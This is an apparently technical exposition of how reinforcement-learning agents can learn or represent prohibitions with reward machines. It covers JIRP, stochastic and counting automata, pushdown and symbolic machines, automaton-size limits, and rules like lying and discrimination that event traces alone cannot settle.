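In the mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the agent has to work out the reward machine from the rewards it receives, whereas in most of the examples so far a designer had already written the rule down. The agent moves around a grid, sometimes slipping, and has to pick up equipment, find gold or platinum, and bring the ore to the marketplace, in that order. Gold sells for about 1 and platinum for about 1.1, but the exact price varies with the ore's purity and the state of the market. Ore found before the equipment earns nothing, and stepping into a trap ends the run with a reward of 0.

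The underlying machine has five states: *start*, *equipped*, *carrying gold*, *carrying platinum* and *finished*. The agent sees only the labels and the rewards, and every reward before the sale is 0.

### Finding the smallest machine that fits

The passive way to learn a machine is to collect runs and look for the simplest machine that explains them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduced an algorithm of this kind, called JIRP, for tasks without noise:

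1. Start with a guess, such as a one-state machine that always gives 0.
2. Train the agent with the current machine, and compare the rewards in each run with the machine's predictions.
3. If they differ, store the run as a counterexample.
4. Find a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces every counterexample, and return to step 2.

During training, the agent uses the real reward to update the machine state it is in and predicted rewards to update the others. A wrong guess therefore distorts the updates to the other states until the agent finds a counterexample.

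Step 4 can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. For a machine with k states, one set of variables describes the arrows and another describes the machine's state after each part of each counterexample. The formula requires exactly one arrow for each state and label set, and outputs that match the observed rewards. If no solution exists, the solver tries k + 1 states.

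In a constructed example, a mining agent can *inspect* the mine or *dig*, but a three-state rule forbids digging before inspecting. If the agent breaks this rule, it loses 1 on that step and every later step of the run. The first guess at the rule is that every reward is 0.

| New counterexample | Rewards | States needed | A smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| dig | −1 | 1 | Every dig costs 1 |
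| inspect, dig | 0, 0 | 2 | Digging costs 1 until the first inspection |
| dig, inspect | −1, −1 | 2 | Digging costs 1 on the first step; after that, digging is free and inspecting costs 1 |
| dig, dig | −1, −1 | 3 | The states are *not inspected*, *inspected* and *violated* |

The third machine looks absurd, but no alternative is possible with only two states. Inspecting first must lead to a state where digging carries no penalty, and digging first must lead to a state where inspecting carries a penalty of 1. The starting state fits neither description, so both arrows must lead to the other state. The best policy under this machine is still to inspect once and then dig, which is also right under the real rule. The fourth run forces the solver to add a third state, and longer runs then determine where the remaining arrows go.

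Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The JIRP experiments used a faster method, which builds a tree with one state for each beginning of a run and merges states as long as the result fits the data. With this method, JIRP is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

With exact minimisation, the guarantee holds if each run can last at least 2^(S+1) × (M + 1) − 1 steps, where S is the number of environment states and M is the number of machine states. For a 12-cell grid and a three-state machine, that is 32,767 steps. In the experiments, runs of 100 to 1,000 steps were enough.

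In one of those experiments, from 2019, a car had to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road and was not allowed to stop at intersections on a priority road. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination without breaking these rules. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. Q-learning with a record of which labels had occurred still earned almost nothing after two million steps, as did a hierarchical method. JIRP needed 150,000 steps in an office grid and 400,000 in a Minecraft-like grid.

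In a typical run, the machine learned for the car differed from the one the experimenters had written. The two gave the same outputs for every label sequence possible on that map, but their outputs might differ on another map.

### When the payoffs vary

Suppose the mining agent twice sells platinum after the same sequence of labels, once for 1.08 and once for 1.13. No ordinary reward machine can reproduce both runs, because it assigns a single reward to each transition. If one walk to market were a step longer, a machine could fit both prices by counting steps, but the next sale would probably require more states.

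A stochastic reward machine assigns each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Its learning algorithm, SRMI, requires a bound ε on how far a reward can be from its mean. A machine fits a run if every observed reward is within ε of the mean for its transition. When a run doesn't fit, SRMI first tries to shift the means without changing the transitions, and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then sets each mean to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards observed on its transition. The rest of the distribution doesn't matter for choosing actions, because machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies.

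Suppose gold sells for between 0.9 and 1.1, platinum sells for between 1.0 and 1.2, and ε is 0.1. After one gold sale at 0.97 and one platinum sale at 1.12, a single mean of 1.05 fits both, so the smallest machine treats the two ores alike. It separates them once the agent has seen two prices more than 0.2 apart. If prices are uniformly distributed, a gold sale and a platinum sale differ by that much one time in eight, so the agent should learn the difference fairly soon.

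The learner may never detect a small fine. Suppose the agent may enter a neighbour's claim once per run, and each further entry gives a reward of exactly −0.15. The rewards for the first and second entry, 0 and −0.15, are both within ε = 0.1 of −0.075, so the learner never needs separate states for them. The convergence proof for SRMI excludes such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same mean if they fit into one interval of width 2ε. For the proof to apply, the fine would have to exceed 0.2, even though it has no noise, because ε depends on the noisiest reward in the task.

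The experiments compared SRMI with JIRP and with a method that replays each counterexample, averages its rewards and then applies an exact learner. Each method had ten runs per task. In the mining task, the averaging method replayed each counterexample 20 times and took longer than SRMI to reach an optimal policy. JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time.

The second task was to plant, water, harvest and sell crops in order. The price depended on the condition of the field, which changed randomly. SRMI learned the optimal policy. The averaging method needed only five samples of each counterexample but got stuck collecting them, because the same run rarely happened twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks. The algorithm is older than the 2025 paper, which extends a 2022 conference paper.

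### Learning by asking questions

An active learner can ask for informative runs instead of waiting for them, as a passive learner must. L*, an active learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the verdict on one sequence of events, which here is whether the agent has broken the rule by the end of it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, for a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

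The learner keeps one history for each automaton state it has found, along with a list of tests, which are possible continuations. It treats two histories as the same state if every test gives the same verdict after both. For the inspection rule, it proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the empty history. Nothing is broken yet, and nothing is broken after *inspect*, so these count as the same state. After *dig*, the rule is broken, which requires a second state. Further events don't repair the breach.
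2. The first proposed automaton therefore has two states and forbids all digging.
3. The answer to the equivalence query is no, with the counterexample "inspect, dig". The learner adds *inspect* to its histories and *dig* to its tests.
4. It fills in the table below.

| History | Broken now? | Broken after another dig? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | Yes | *not inspected* |
| inspect | No | No | *inspected* |
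| dig | Yes | Yes | *violated* |
| inspect, inspect | No | No | *inspected* |
| inspect, dig | No | No | *inspected* |
| dig, inspect | Yes | Yes | *violated* |
| dig, dig | Yes | Yes | *violated* |

Each of the last four histories matches one of the first three, so the second proposal has three states, and it is correct. The table depends on verdicts for 11 different sequences, 5 of which break the rule.

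An agent in a new environment usually has nobody to answer its queries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) have the agent answer membership queries itself by acting out the sequence and seeing whether a reward follows. For an equivalence query, the agent explores until a run contradicts the proposed automaton. Gaon and Brafman proved that this leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

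In the first of two tasks used to test the method, the agent chose among several levers and earned a reward for a pattern such as pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. L* did much better than a state-merging method, because the agent could easily produce any sequence of pulls.

The second task was a 5 × 5 grid in which a robot's moves went as intended only 60% of the time. When the reward was for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains, L* combined with a model-based learner made little progress in 25 million steps, because the robot seldom produced the requested sequences. The automata also read the robot's full state instead of a few chosen labels, and L* produced a large automaton that fitted the particular map. State merging did better with this reward, but when the reward was for picking fruit right after two moves to the right, L* found the best policy and state merging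 did not.

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) adapts L* to reward machines. The agent returns to the start for each new query, so the method needs an environment that can be reset. In a treasure hunt similar to the mining task, the agent learned the correct machine in all ten trials at each of three levels of slipperiness. This took between 244 and 341 attempted queries on average, and about eight minutes. Actions taken to answer queries did not count towards the agent's total reward, which is a serious omission if some of those actions are violations.

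### Unreliable labels

The methods above assume correct labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) dropped this assumption with an algorithm called Prob-IRM. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extended the algorithm to continuous environments.

Even a good sensor can be misleading about rare events. In an office with 108 cells and two coffee machines, suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when the robot is at a machine and when it isn't. If every cell is equally likely, a detection means the robot is at a coffee machine with a probability of only

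(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 65%.

For a forbidden area of one cell, the same calculation gives 48%, so a reported entry is slightly more likely to be false than true.

Prob-IRM turns each noisy run into several possible runs by sampling each label according to its probability. It then searches for a machine that balances simplicity against the number and weight of the examples it fails to explain. The algorithm compares its probabilistic estimate of the final machine state with the run's actual outcome (success, failure or neither). It relearns the machine when the average error exceeds a threshold, rather than after a single contradiction. It assumes that the agent always knows how a run ended.

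This tolerance for errors could make the learner treat rare violations as noise. Prob-IRM therefore weights examples so that a few failures can count as much in total as many successes. An agent with a good policy may also stop producing failures, leaving none in the new data, so the algorithm generates artificial examples from its current machine. These can preserve a ban the machine already contains but can't reveal a missing one.

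In the 2026 experiments, agents trained with Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than a recurrent network.

### Violations that nobody should produce

JIRP's convergence proof relies on the agent eventually trying every possible run, which for a prohibition includes every kind of violation. This is acceptable for a simulated car but not for one on a real road.

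A second constructed mining rule shows what can happen when violations are missing. The agent must not dig before an inspection. It must also never dig after a gas alarm, even if someone inspects the mine again. Each wrongful dig costs 1. The correct machine has three states: *not inspected*, *inspected* and *closed*. Suppose the data consist of two runs:

- "dig", with a reward of −1
- "inspect, inspect, dig, dig, alarm", with rewards of 0 throughout, after which everyone leaves

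A two-state machine can explain these runs. Digging carries a penalty of 1 in *not inspected* and none in *inspected*. The alarm transition from *inspected* can stay there or lead back to *not inspected*, and the runs fit both versions equally well. With the first version, the agent may keep digging through the alarm, and with the second, it may dig again after a new inspection. Both behaviours are wrong, and another hundred careful runs like the second run would not correct either one.

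The run "inspect, alarm, inspect, dig", ending in a reward of −1, would force the solver to add a third state. But someone would have to dig in a mine full of gas to produce that run. If the agent no longer receives penalties after training, even digging there would not correct the machine.

Active learning has the same difficulty when the agent answers queries by acting. Gaon and Brafman also set a limit on the number of attempts, after which they recorded the sequence as unrewarded. If the automaton is meant to recognise violations, the equivalent shortcut would be to record as permitted a sequence that the agent failed to complete.

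Suppose a safety switch cuts the power to the drill after every alarm, so the agent can never finish the dangerous sequence. Rens and Raskin point out that the answer to a query about an impossible sequence can be arbitrary, since it never affects the agent's choices. That is true while the switch works, but if the company moves the agent to a mine without one, the arbitrary answer becomes part of the rule the agent follows.

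### Learning a ban without breaking it

The simplest remedy is to ask a person. A supervisor who knows the inspection rule can give all 11 verdicts in the table without anyone digging illegally. For the gas rule, L* in its reward-machine form would itself generate a query about digging after an alarm. The answer would lead it to propose the two-state machine in which an alarm cancels the inspection. Only the equivalence query could then reveal that a new inspection doesn't help, and the supervisor would have to think of that case to answer it correctly. People will probably find this harder than judging a sequence described to them.

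An agent can also avoid violations by learning from demonstrations, if it treats whatever nobody does as forbidden, as Scheutz and Little's agent did in the supermarket. No miner digs after an alarm, so the agent wouldn't either. But if every demonstrator happened to collect gold, the agent would conclude that platinum was forbidden too. The demonstrations must also record the alarm, as with contamination in the hospital, so the designer has to suspect in advance that the alarm matters.

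The supervisor could instead compare two described runs. Suppose they judge "inspect, alarm, inspect, dig" to be worse than "inspect, dig, alarm, inspect". Both two-state machines give these runs a total reward of 0, so adding the comparison to the solver's constraints forces it to use a third state. The comparison doesn't determine the size of the penalty, though, and it could mislead the learner if the supervisor preferred one run for a reason unrelated to the rule.

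Designers who know part of the rule can add the dangerous run and its penalty to the data as if it had happened. Prob-IRM's program for finding machines accepts examples with infinite weight, which any solution must satisfy, so giving the run infinite weight would prevent it from being treated as noise. Alternatively, designers can write a separate automaton for the alarm and run it alongside the learned machine.

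If the rule is in a safety manual, a language model might be able to turn the text into a machine, much as *RM-VLM* does with task descriptions. The agent then doesn't have to break the rule to learn it, but the model has to resolve whatever the manual leaves open. For example, "No digging after a gas alarm" doesn't say whether digging is allowed again after a new inspection. The designer can check the machine against recorded runs, as JIRP does with the machines it infers. But if none of those runs includes digging after an alarm, they can't show whether the model got the alarm rule right.

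## A ban on taking out more than was put in, which no finite automaton can track

In this constructed example, the households on a street share a pantry, and no household may take out more jars than it has put in. A robot runs errands to the pantry for one household. It moves one jar at a time, so each step has the label *deposits*, *withdraws* or neither. No finite automaton can track this rule, unlike the ban on reusing codes, which needed a huge automaton but had a finite one for every code length.

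### Which rules have a finite automaton

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general criterion for when a finite automaton can track a rule. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation is either allowed after both or forbidden after both. A finite automaton can track the rule exactly when all histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

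The proof has two parts. First, if an automaton is in the same state after two histories, it gives the same verdict on whatever follows. Histories from different groups must therefore lead to different states, so a finite automaton can handle only finitely many groups. Conversely, if there are finitely many groups, they can serve as the automaton's states. Two equivalent histories are still equivalent after the same further event, so the current group and the next event determine the next group.

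*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) compares two automata that detect three *a*'s in a row. One stores the last two letters, and the other stores only how many *a*'s the history ends with, which takes fewer states. If *a* means ringing a neighbour's doorbell, this is a ban on ringing three times in a row. Histories then fall into four groups, which are those that end with no ring, one ring or two rings, and those in which the robot has already broken the rule. The automaton that stores the last two steps also distinguishes "ring, pause" from "pause, pause", although the same continuations break the rule after either.

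### Why the pantry rule has none

Suppose the robot has put in i jars in one history and j jars in another, where i is smaller than j. If it now takes out j jars, it breaks the rule in the first history and keeps it in the second. The two histories therefore belong to different groups. This is true of every pair of different numbers, so there are infinitely many groups, and no finite automaton can track the rule.

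An automaton with 1,000 states must be in the same state after at least two of the 1,001 histories that consist of 0 to 1,000 deposits. Suppose these are the histories with three and seven deposits. After seven withdrawals, the automaton gives the same verdict on both. Either it allows a household to take out seven jars after putting in three, or it reports a violation by a household that took out exactly what it had put in.

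LTLf, LDLf, pure-past formulas and ordinary reward machines therefore cannot express the pantry rule either. The limit also affects less obvious cases. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021) studies processes in which both rewards and transition probabilities may depend on the past, but only in ways that a finite automaton can track. Its opening example is a robotic waiter that serves what guests have ordered, after which the guests pay for everything it brought. A finite automaton can check that an order came before the food, but it can check the payment only if the bill has a maximum.

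### Caps, horizons and stricter rules

If the household's shelf holds at most B jars and the robot cannot deposit anything when the shelf is full, the balance is always between 0 and B. With one state for each possible balance and one for *violated*, the automaton has B + 2 states, or 42 for a shelf of 40 jars.

A finite automaton is also enough if the length of the run is limited. For a robot that takes at most 1,000 steps, the automaton needs 502 states, one for each balance from 0 to 500 and one for *violated*. It can treat all balances of 500 or more alike, because a robot that has used 500 steps to deposit jars has only 500 left, too few to take out 501. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) recounts that Shallit and Breitbart used the name *automaticity* for the size of the smallest automaton that agrees with a rule on all traces up to a given length.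 For n steps, the automaticity of the pantry rule is n/2 + 2, rounded down. The automaton has to grow with the limit, so if the household keeps the robot for another 1,000 steps, the designer has to replace it with one of 1,002 states.

The pantry could instead display the household's balance. The rule would then be Markovian, since it only forbids withdrawing when the display reads 0. But if the balance has no limit, the environment has infinitely many states. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard equations for discounted values still have a solution in such a process if the rewards are bounded, but no table can hold that solution. A light that shows only whether the household has any credit would keep the environment finite from the robot's point of view, but someone else would have to track the balance.

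The designer can also put the cap in the automaton, so that its count stops at B and further deposits don't raise it. The count is then never higher than the true balance, so a robot that obeys this rule also obeys the original. But the rule forbids some withdrawals that the original permits. With B = 100, a household that has put in 150 jars can take out only 100 of them. Any errors must be of this kind, forbidding too much rather than too little, because an automaton that missed some withdrawals would let the household take jars that belong to others.

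No finite automaton is the best substitute for the pantry rule. Any finite automaton that rules out every breach also rules out some trace that the rule permits. The designer can always add an exception for that trace, which produces a larger finite automaton.

A stricter rule can also lead the robot to act wrongly. Side constraints leave people free to do anything the constraints do not forbid, so the household is entitled to its other 50 jars. If the household has promised 120 jars to a street party, the stricter rule makes the robot break that promise to avoid a wrong it was never going to commit.

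### How much memory common prohibitions need

The Myhill–Nerode criterion applies to any prohibition worded precisely enough to determine whether each trace violates it. The rules in the table are constructed examples, and the state counts exclude the *violated* state.

| Prohibition | States needed | What the count assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Consent.* Do not use a person's things without her current consent. | 2 per person, so 2ⁿ for n people | The list of people is fixed. |
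| *Limited use.* Do not use the guest pass more than k times. | k + 1 | Nobody can add further uses. |
| *Deadline.* Do not let d steps pass after an offence without apologising. | d + 1 | One apology covers all earlier offences. |
| *Promises to named people.* Do not leave town while you owe any of n people a promised visit. | 2ⁿ | The n people are known in advance. |
| *Promises to anyone.* Do not leave town while you owe anybody a promised visit. | Infinitely many | There is no limit on how many people may receive a promise. |
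| *Double punishment.* Do not punish an offence twice. | 2ᵐ for m offences | The list of offences is fixed. |
| *Restitution.* Do not leave before you have returned all the money you took. | Infinitely many | There is no limit on the amount. |
| *Proportionality.* Do not punish an offence more severely than it deserves. | g + 1 for g grades of severity | Each offence gets one punishment before the next offence occurs. |
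| *Accumulated harm.* Do not expose a worker to more than L units of radiation in total. | L + 1 | Each dose is a whole number of units. |

Small changes in the assumptions can change whether a finite automaton can track a rule. If guests can buy more uses of the pass whenever they like, the limit on uses becomes equivalent to the pantry rule. Restitution of a particular bicycle takes two states, because the bicycle is either back with its owner or not. Proportionality requires infinitely many states if a court can add up any number of small punishments and compare the sum with a harm of any size.

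A rule with a deadline still needs only finitely many states, but the number can be large. If every offence needs its own apology, the number of states rises from d + 1 to 2ᵈ, for the same reason as in the rule about confidential messages.

A finite automaton cannot enforce a limit on accumulated harm if a dose can be any fraction of a unit, because it would need a different state for every total below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and two workers have totals of 0.5 and 0.6. A further dose of 0.45 is permissible for the first but too much for the second. For any two different totals below the limit, some dose is permissible after the smaller but not the larger. A stricter rule that rounds every dose up to the next hundredth needs only 101 states, but it would send a worker home after 100 doses of 0.001, which add up to a tenth of the limit. Rounding to the nearest hundredth is worse,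 because it would count each of these doses as zero and let a worker receive any number of them.

When an agent can make promises to anyone, what it must remember depends on whether it has to know who is owed what. Suppose a soup kitchen promises a meal to everyone who asks, and it must not close while a promise is outstanding. If the meals are all alike and the guests queue, the kitchen only has to store the number of guests still waiting. That number has no limit, so the rule needs infinitely many states, but one stored number can represent all of them. If each guest gets a different meal, the kitchen needs a list of names.

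In any real legal system, enforcing the ban on double punishment means remembering an open-ended list of offences. A limitation period can make that list finite. If courts cannot punish an offence after ten years, they can delete older records, and a limit on how many cases they handle each year then bounds the memory needed.

### Counting reward automata

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking, a finite automaton can represent any rule that a computer enforces. A programmer would store the pantry balance as a number. The theorem matters for methods that list automaton states one by one, and for agents that have to learn separately what to do in each state.

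*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. A counting reward automaton has finitely many states and k counters, each holding a non-negative integer. Each transition depends on the current state, the labels and whether each counter is zero. It moves the automaton to its next state, changes each counter by a fixed amount and outputs a reward. The automaton may also make a transition without reading a label.

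One counter and the states *open* and *violated* are enough for the pantry rule:

| Label in *open* | Counter | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *deposits* | Any value | +1 | *open* | 0 |
| *withdraws* | Above 0 | −1 | *open* | 0 |
| *withdraws* | 0 | 0 | *violated* | −1 |

A variant can also handle the duty to make amends. The third row then leads to a state called *in debt* instead of *violated*, and the same counter records how many jars the household owes beyond the first. Each further withdrawal adds 1 to the counter and incurs another penalty. Deposits reduce the debt, and the automaton returns to *open* only when the debt is gone. Without this state, a household that had taken ten jars too many would earn a credit with its next deposit.

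Any reward machine is a counting reward automaton that never uses its counters. Two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of what a computer program can do. This generality is a serious problem for prohibitions, because no procedure can decide, for every two-counter automaton, whether it can ever reach *violated*. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem.

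Although the written automaton is small, the agent in Bester and colleagues' method has to fill a large table, because it learns on a product process whose states contain the exact value of every counter. They keep the table finite by limiting the length of a run. If a run lasts at most 1,000 steps and each step adds at most 1 to a counter, no counter exceeds 1,000. A robot that moves among 12 cells then has 12 × 1,001 = 12,012 product states in *open*. A second counter, perhaps for shared tools, raises this to about 12 million.

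To speed up learning, Bester and colleagues extended counterfactual experience to the counters, so each move also updates the table for every value a counter might have had.

They compared this method with reward machines on a grid where the agent had to visit A until the mark there changed to B, then visit B and C, and finally visit D as often as it had visited A. One counting automaton covered every number of visits, whereas reward machines required a separate machine and policy for each number, and the size of each machine grew in proportion to that number. In 40 trials per method, the counting automaton needed far fewer steps in the environment. This mostly shows the advantage of training one policy instead of many. Once a horizon limits the counter, the algorithm makes the same updates as it would with one large reward machine with a state for each counter value.

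Another task is closer to the pantry rule. In an office, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person with mail, and delivers everything. It fails at once if it makes or delivers the wrong number of coffees. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, however much mail there is. A reward machine needs a state for every combination of sub-task and counter values, and the experimenters had to write a program to generate the reward machine. The smaller automaton is easier for a person to check, which is valuable when the rule is a prohibition.

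### Pushdown reward machines

A counter records how many things happened but not in what order. Varricchione and colleagues instead use a stack, a list that the machine can change only at the top. In a pushdown reward machine, a transition depends on the current state, the label and the top symbol. The transition can remove that symbol or replace it with others, and it can output a reward.

In one example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then leave by retracing its path. The machine adds each move to its stack on the way in. On the way out, the next move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. A stack would also work for a prohibition. A rescue robot, for example, might be forbidden to leave a damaged building by any route except the one it came in by, because it knows no other route to be safe.

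A stack can replace a single counter. For the pantry rule, a pushdown machine adds a token to the stack for each deposit and removes one for each withdrawal, and a special symbol at the bottom marks a balance of zero. Varricchione and colleagues show how to translate any one-counter reward automaton into a pushdown machine in this way. Pushdown machines are strictly more expressive than automata with one counter and strictly less expressive than automata with two or more.

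One stack cannot track separate balances for jars and tools, for example, because reaching the jar tokens could mean discarding the tool tokens above them. The designer can handle this without a more powerful machine by running two one-counter machines side by side, each with its own penalty. The designer can also check whether a single pushdown machine can reach *violated*, which isn't possible in general for a machine with two counters.

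### What the agent sees of the stack

Varricchione and colleagues consider agents that see the whole stack and agents that see only the top k symbols. In a maze with four directions, paths of up to ten moves can produce 1,398,101 different stacks. An agent that sees only the top symbol distinguishes five cases, one for each direction and one for the empty stack.

Whether an action breaks the rule on the current step depends only on the machine's state, the label and the top symbol of the stack. A shield that looks one step ahead therefore doesn't need the rest of the stack. The robot at the pantry needs to know only whether its household has any credit, although the machine behind the shield needs unlimited memory to track that credit. With 12 cells, the agent's table then covers 24 situations instead of 12,012.

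Seeing only the top symbol of the stack may not be enough for planning. If a recipe takes three jars and the household has credit for two, a robot that sees only "credit" may make a useless trip. Varricchione and colleagues show this with an agent that must order soap for between one and five paint stains. Ordering i units costs i/(i + 1), so one order of five units costs 0.83, while five orders of one unit cost 2.5. They trained five agents, which saw between one and five symbols of the stack. Performance improved with each additional symbol, and only the agent that saw the full stack was optimal.

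The paper also shows that seeing the top k stack symbols is as good as seeing the whole stack if any two situations that differ only below those symbols have the same value and the same best actions. A designer can check this condition by limiting the stack to the length of a run and solving the resulting finite process. The condition is stronger than the proof needs, because the agent needs only the best actions to be the same. In the maze, for example, a longer way back lowers the discounted value of a situation but doesn't change the next correct move.

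In their experiments, the agents that saw only the top symbol usually learned best:

| Task | Top symbol only | Whole stack | Counting automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit C as often as A | Learned | Improved late | Learned with counterfactual experience, improved late without it |
| Retrace the path, 5 × 5 maze | Learned | Learned | Learned only without counterfactual experience |
| Retrace the path, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes | Learned | Failed | Failed |

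The counting automaton's maze results need careful interpretation because it stored the path as a single base-4 number and could only add constants to it, so the number of operations per step grew exponentially with the path's length. Runs also had a wall-clock time limit, which probably cut many of them short. Counterfactual experience added more computation because it required an update for every possible counter value. Varricchione and colleagues don't claim that stacks are always better, and for tasks that only compare two counts, a stack and a counter take up about the same space.

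Training on short tasks sometimes carried over to longer ones. Agents trained on four deliveries were tested on eight. Those trained with a hierarchical method, in which lower-level policies saw only the top symbol, learned to make all eight reliably. An ordinary automaton with a state for each number of remaining deliveries would have had states that the agent never visited in training.

The last experiment used a continuous world of moving balls. The agent touched eight numbered balls, then had to go back through their numbers in reverse order, touching one extra ball for each odd number and a different one for each even number. On the smaller map, the agent with the pushdown machine succeeded almost from the start, while a recurrent network improved but remained erratic. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine learned the task. None of these experiments measured how often an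 agent broke a prohibition while learning.

Neither a stack nor a few counters can conveniently store the soup kitchen's list of names. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build reward machines on a language for monitoring programs while they run. The language has its own memory, which lets designers specify rewards that no finite automaton can express. They say ordinary reward machines lack both counting and conditions with parameters. A parameter could stand for the guest who received a promise, so one rule would cover every guest.

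### Machines that test the environment's state

Symbolic reward machines can use numbers too, but they do not store them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, each transition has a condition on the environment's state, such as x ≥ 2 ∧ x < 3, where the variables can take any real value. The machine has finitely many states and no counters.

If the pantry displays its balance, a symbolic machine can test whether the balance was at least 1 before a withdrawal, as long as the environment's state still contains that earlier balance. Without a display, it cannot add up past deposits, and neither can an ordinary reward machine. An earlier proposal by Zhou and Li, under the same name, lets conditions refer to the entire trajectory. Such a condition could express the pantry rule directly, but it would then hold the memory itself, making the machine's states unnecessary.

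When the designer supplies the machine, learning works as it does with ordinary reward machines. On two tasks in an office grid, the symbolic and ordinary versions gave identical results from the same random seeds. A deep Q-network that saw the last 100 states did worse on continuous tasks, even though those states should have covered everything it needed to remember.

An agent can also learn the conditions from experience, much as JIRP learns a machine's transitions. The designer provides a template with blanks, and a solver fills in numbers that fit the observed rewards. The template used in the experiments puts a lower and an upper limit on each variable. It would not suit a pantry with two displays, one for jars put in and one for jars taken out, because it compares each display with a constant and the rule compares the displays with each other. A template of the form "taken out ≤ put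 in" would work, but to write it the designer would have to know roughly what the rule was.

In the discrete office, the learned machines gave the right reward on every trajectory that could occur. In the continuous office, the learned boundaries of one room were off by up to 0.002 units, so the machine gave wrong rewards in a thin strip along the walls. For a forbidden area, the designer could widen the learned boundaries slightly, but this again makes the rule stricter and forbids some positions that the original rule permits.

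## Lying, discrimination and intended harm, which the recorded events may not settle

No finite automaton can track the pantry rule, because none has enough memory. Other prohibitions depend on facts missing from the labels, and extra memory doesn't help with those. An automaton reads only the labels, so it must give the same verdict to any two runs with the same trace, even if it has an unlimited stack. The Myhill–Nerode criterion does not apply to these prohibitions, because it assumes that every trace has one verdict.

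The two agents in each row of this table leave the same trace, but many people would say that only the second does wrong. The pilots are a standard example in moral philosophy, and the other pairs are invented.

| Prohibition | What both traces record | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | A seller says that a car has never crashed, but it has. | Trusts forged papers | Knows about the crash |
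| Intended harm | A pilot bombs a weapons factory, and people living next to it die. | Wants to destroy the factory | Wants the deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender |
| Discrimination | A bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns 30,000. | Refuses everyone who earns under 35,000 | Refuses all women |
| Undue risk | A drone carries infectious samples over a playground, and nothing falls. | Has a container that almost never opens | Has a container that opens on one flight in ten |

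### What the seller believed and what the pilot wanted

On the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A label for false statements would therefore misidentify some lies. It would apply to the honest mistake of the seller who trusted forged papers, and it would miss the lie of a seller who confuses two cars, wrongly believes that this one has crashed, and says that it hasn't.

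The pilots illustrate the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible if the good at stake is great enough, even though causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. If everyone near the factory survived, the first pilot's plan would still work, but the second pilot's would fail.

If an agent stores an explicit plan, a designer can run this test by deleting the deaths from the agent's model and checking whether the plan still reaches its goal. A policy that only assigns actions to states is harder to test, because many goals can produce the same policy. Its behaviour in other situations provides some evidence. For example, the second pilot would have had no reason to fly if the residents had moved away.

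Some philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, deny that an agent's intentions determine whether an act is permissible in such cases. On their view, the second pilot has a worse character, but either both raids are permissible or neither is. If they are right, an automaton should give both pilots the same verdict.

### Discrimination as a comparison of runs

Suppose one bank lends to everybody and another lends to nobody. Neither treats women differently from men. An automaton that checks one trace at a time must therefore accept both "a man applies, the bank lends" and "a woman applies, the bank refuses". But a third bank, which lends to all men and no women, produces only these two traces, so the automaton accepts everything it does.

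The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements of this kind in 2008. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of traces the system can produce is one of those sets. A typical example from computer security is the requirement that a program's secret inputs must not affect what outsiders can observe. The ban on discrimination has the same form, with the applicant's sex in place of the secret inputs.

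An automaton can still compare two runs if it reads both at once. For example, an auditor could run two copies of the bank's lending program on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and feed the automaton the pairs of labels. Two states are enough, one for "no difference so far" and one for "different decisions".

This test requires a program that the auditor can copy and rerun, and someone has to decide what "differ only in sex" means. If the woman's application shows a gap in employment for maternity leave, and the auditor gives the imaginary man the same gap, a bank that rejects everyone with such gaps passes the test. If the bank's decisions are partly random, the auditor also has to compare probabilities. A single pair of decisions can't show that a bank lends to 60% of men and 40% of otherwise identical women, because a bank that tossed a coin for every applicant could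 produce the same pair.

### Norms that mention beliefs

A designer can make a norm depend on the agent's beliefs instead of relying on a trace of outward events. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic in which O(x | c) means that x is obligatory given c, and F(x | c) means that x is forbidden given c, where c can refer to what agents believe. In this logic, agents' beliefs may be false, but they are consistent, and each agent knows what it believes.

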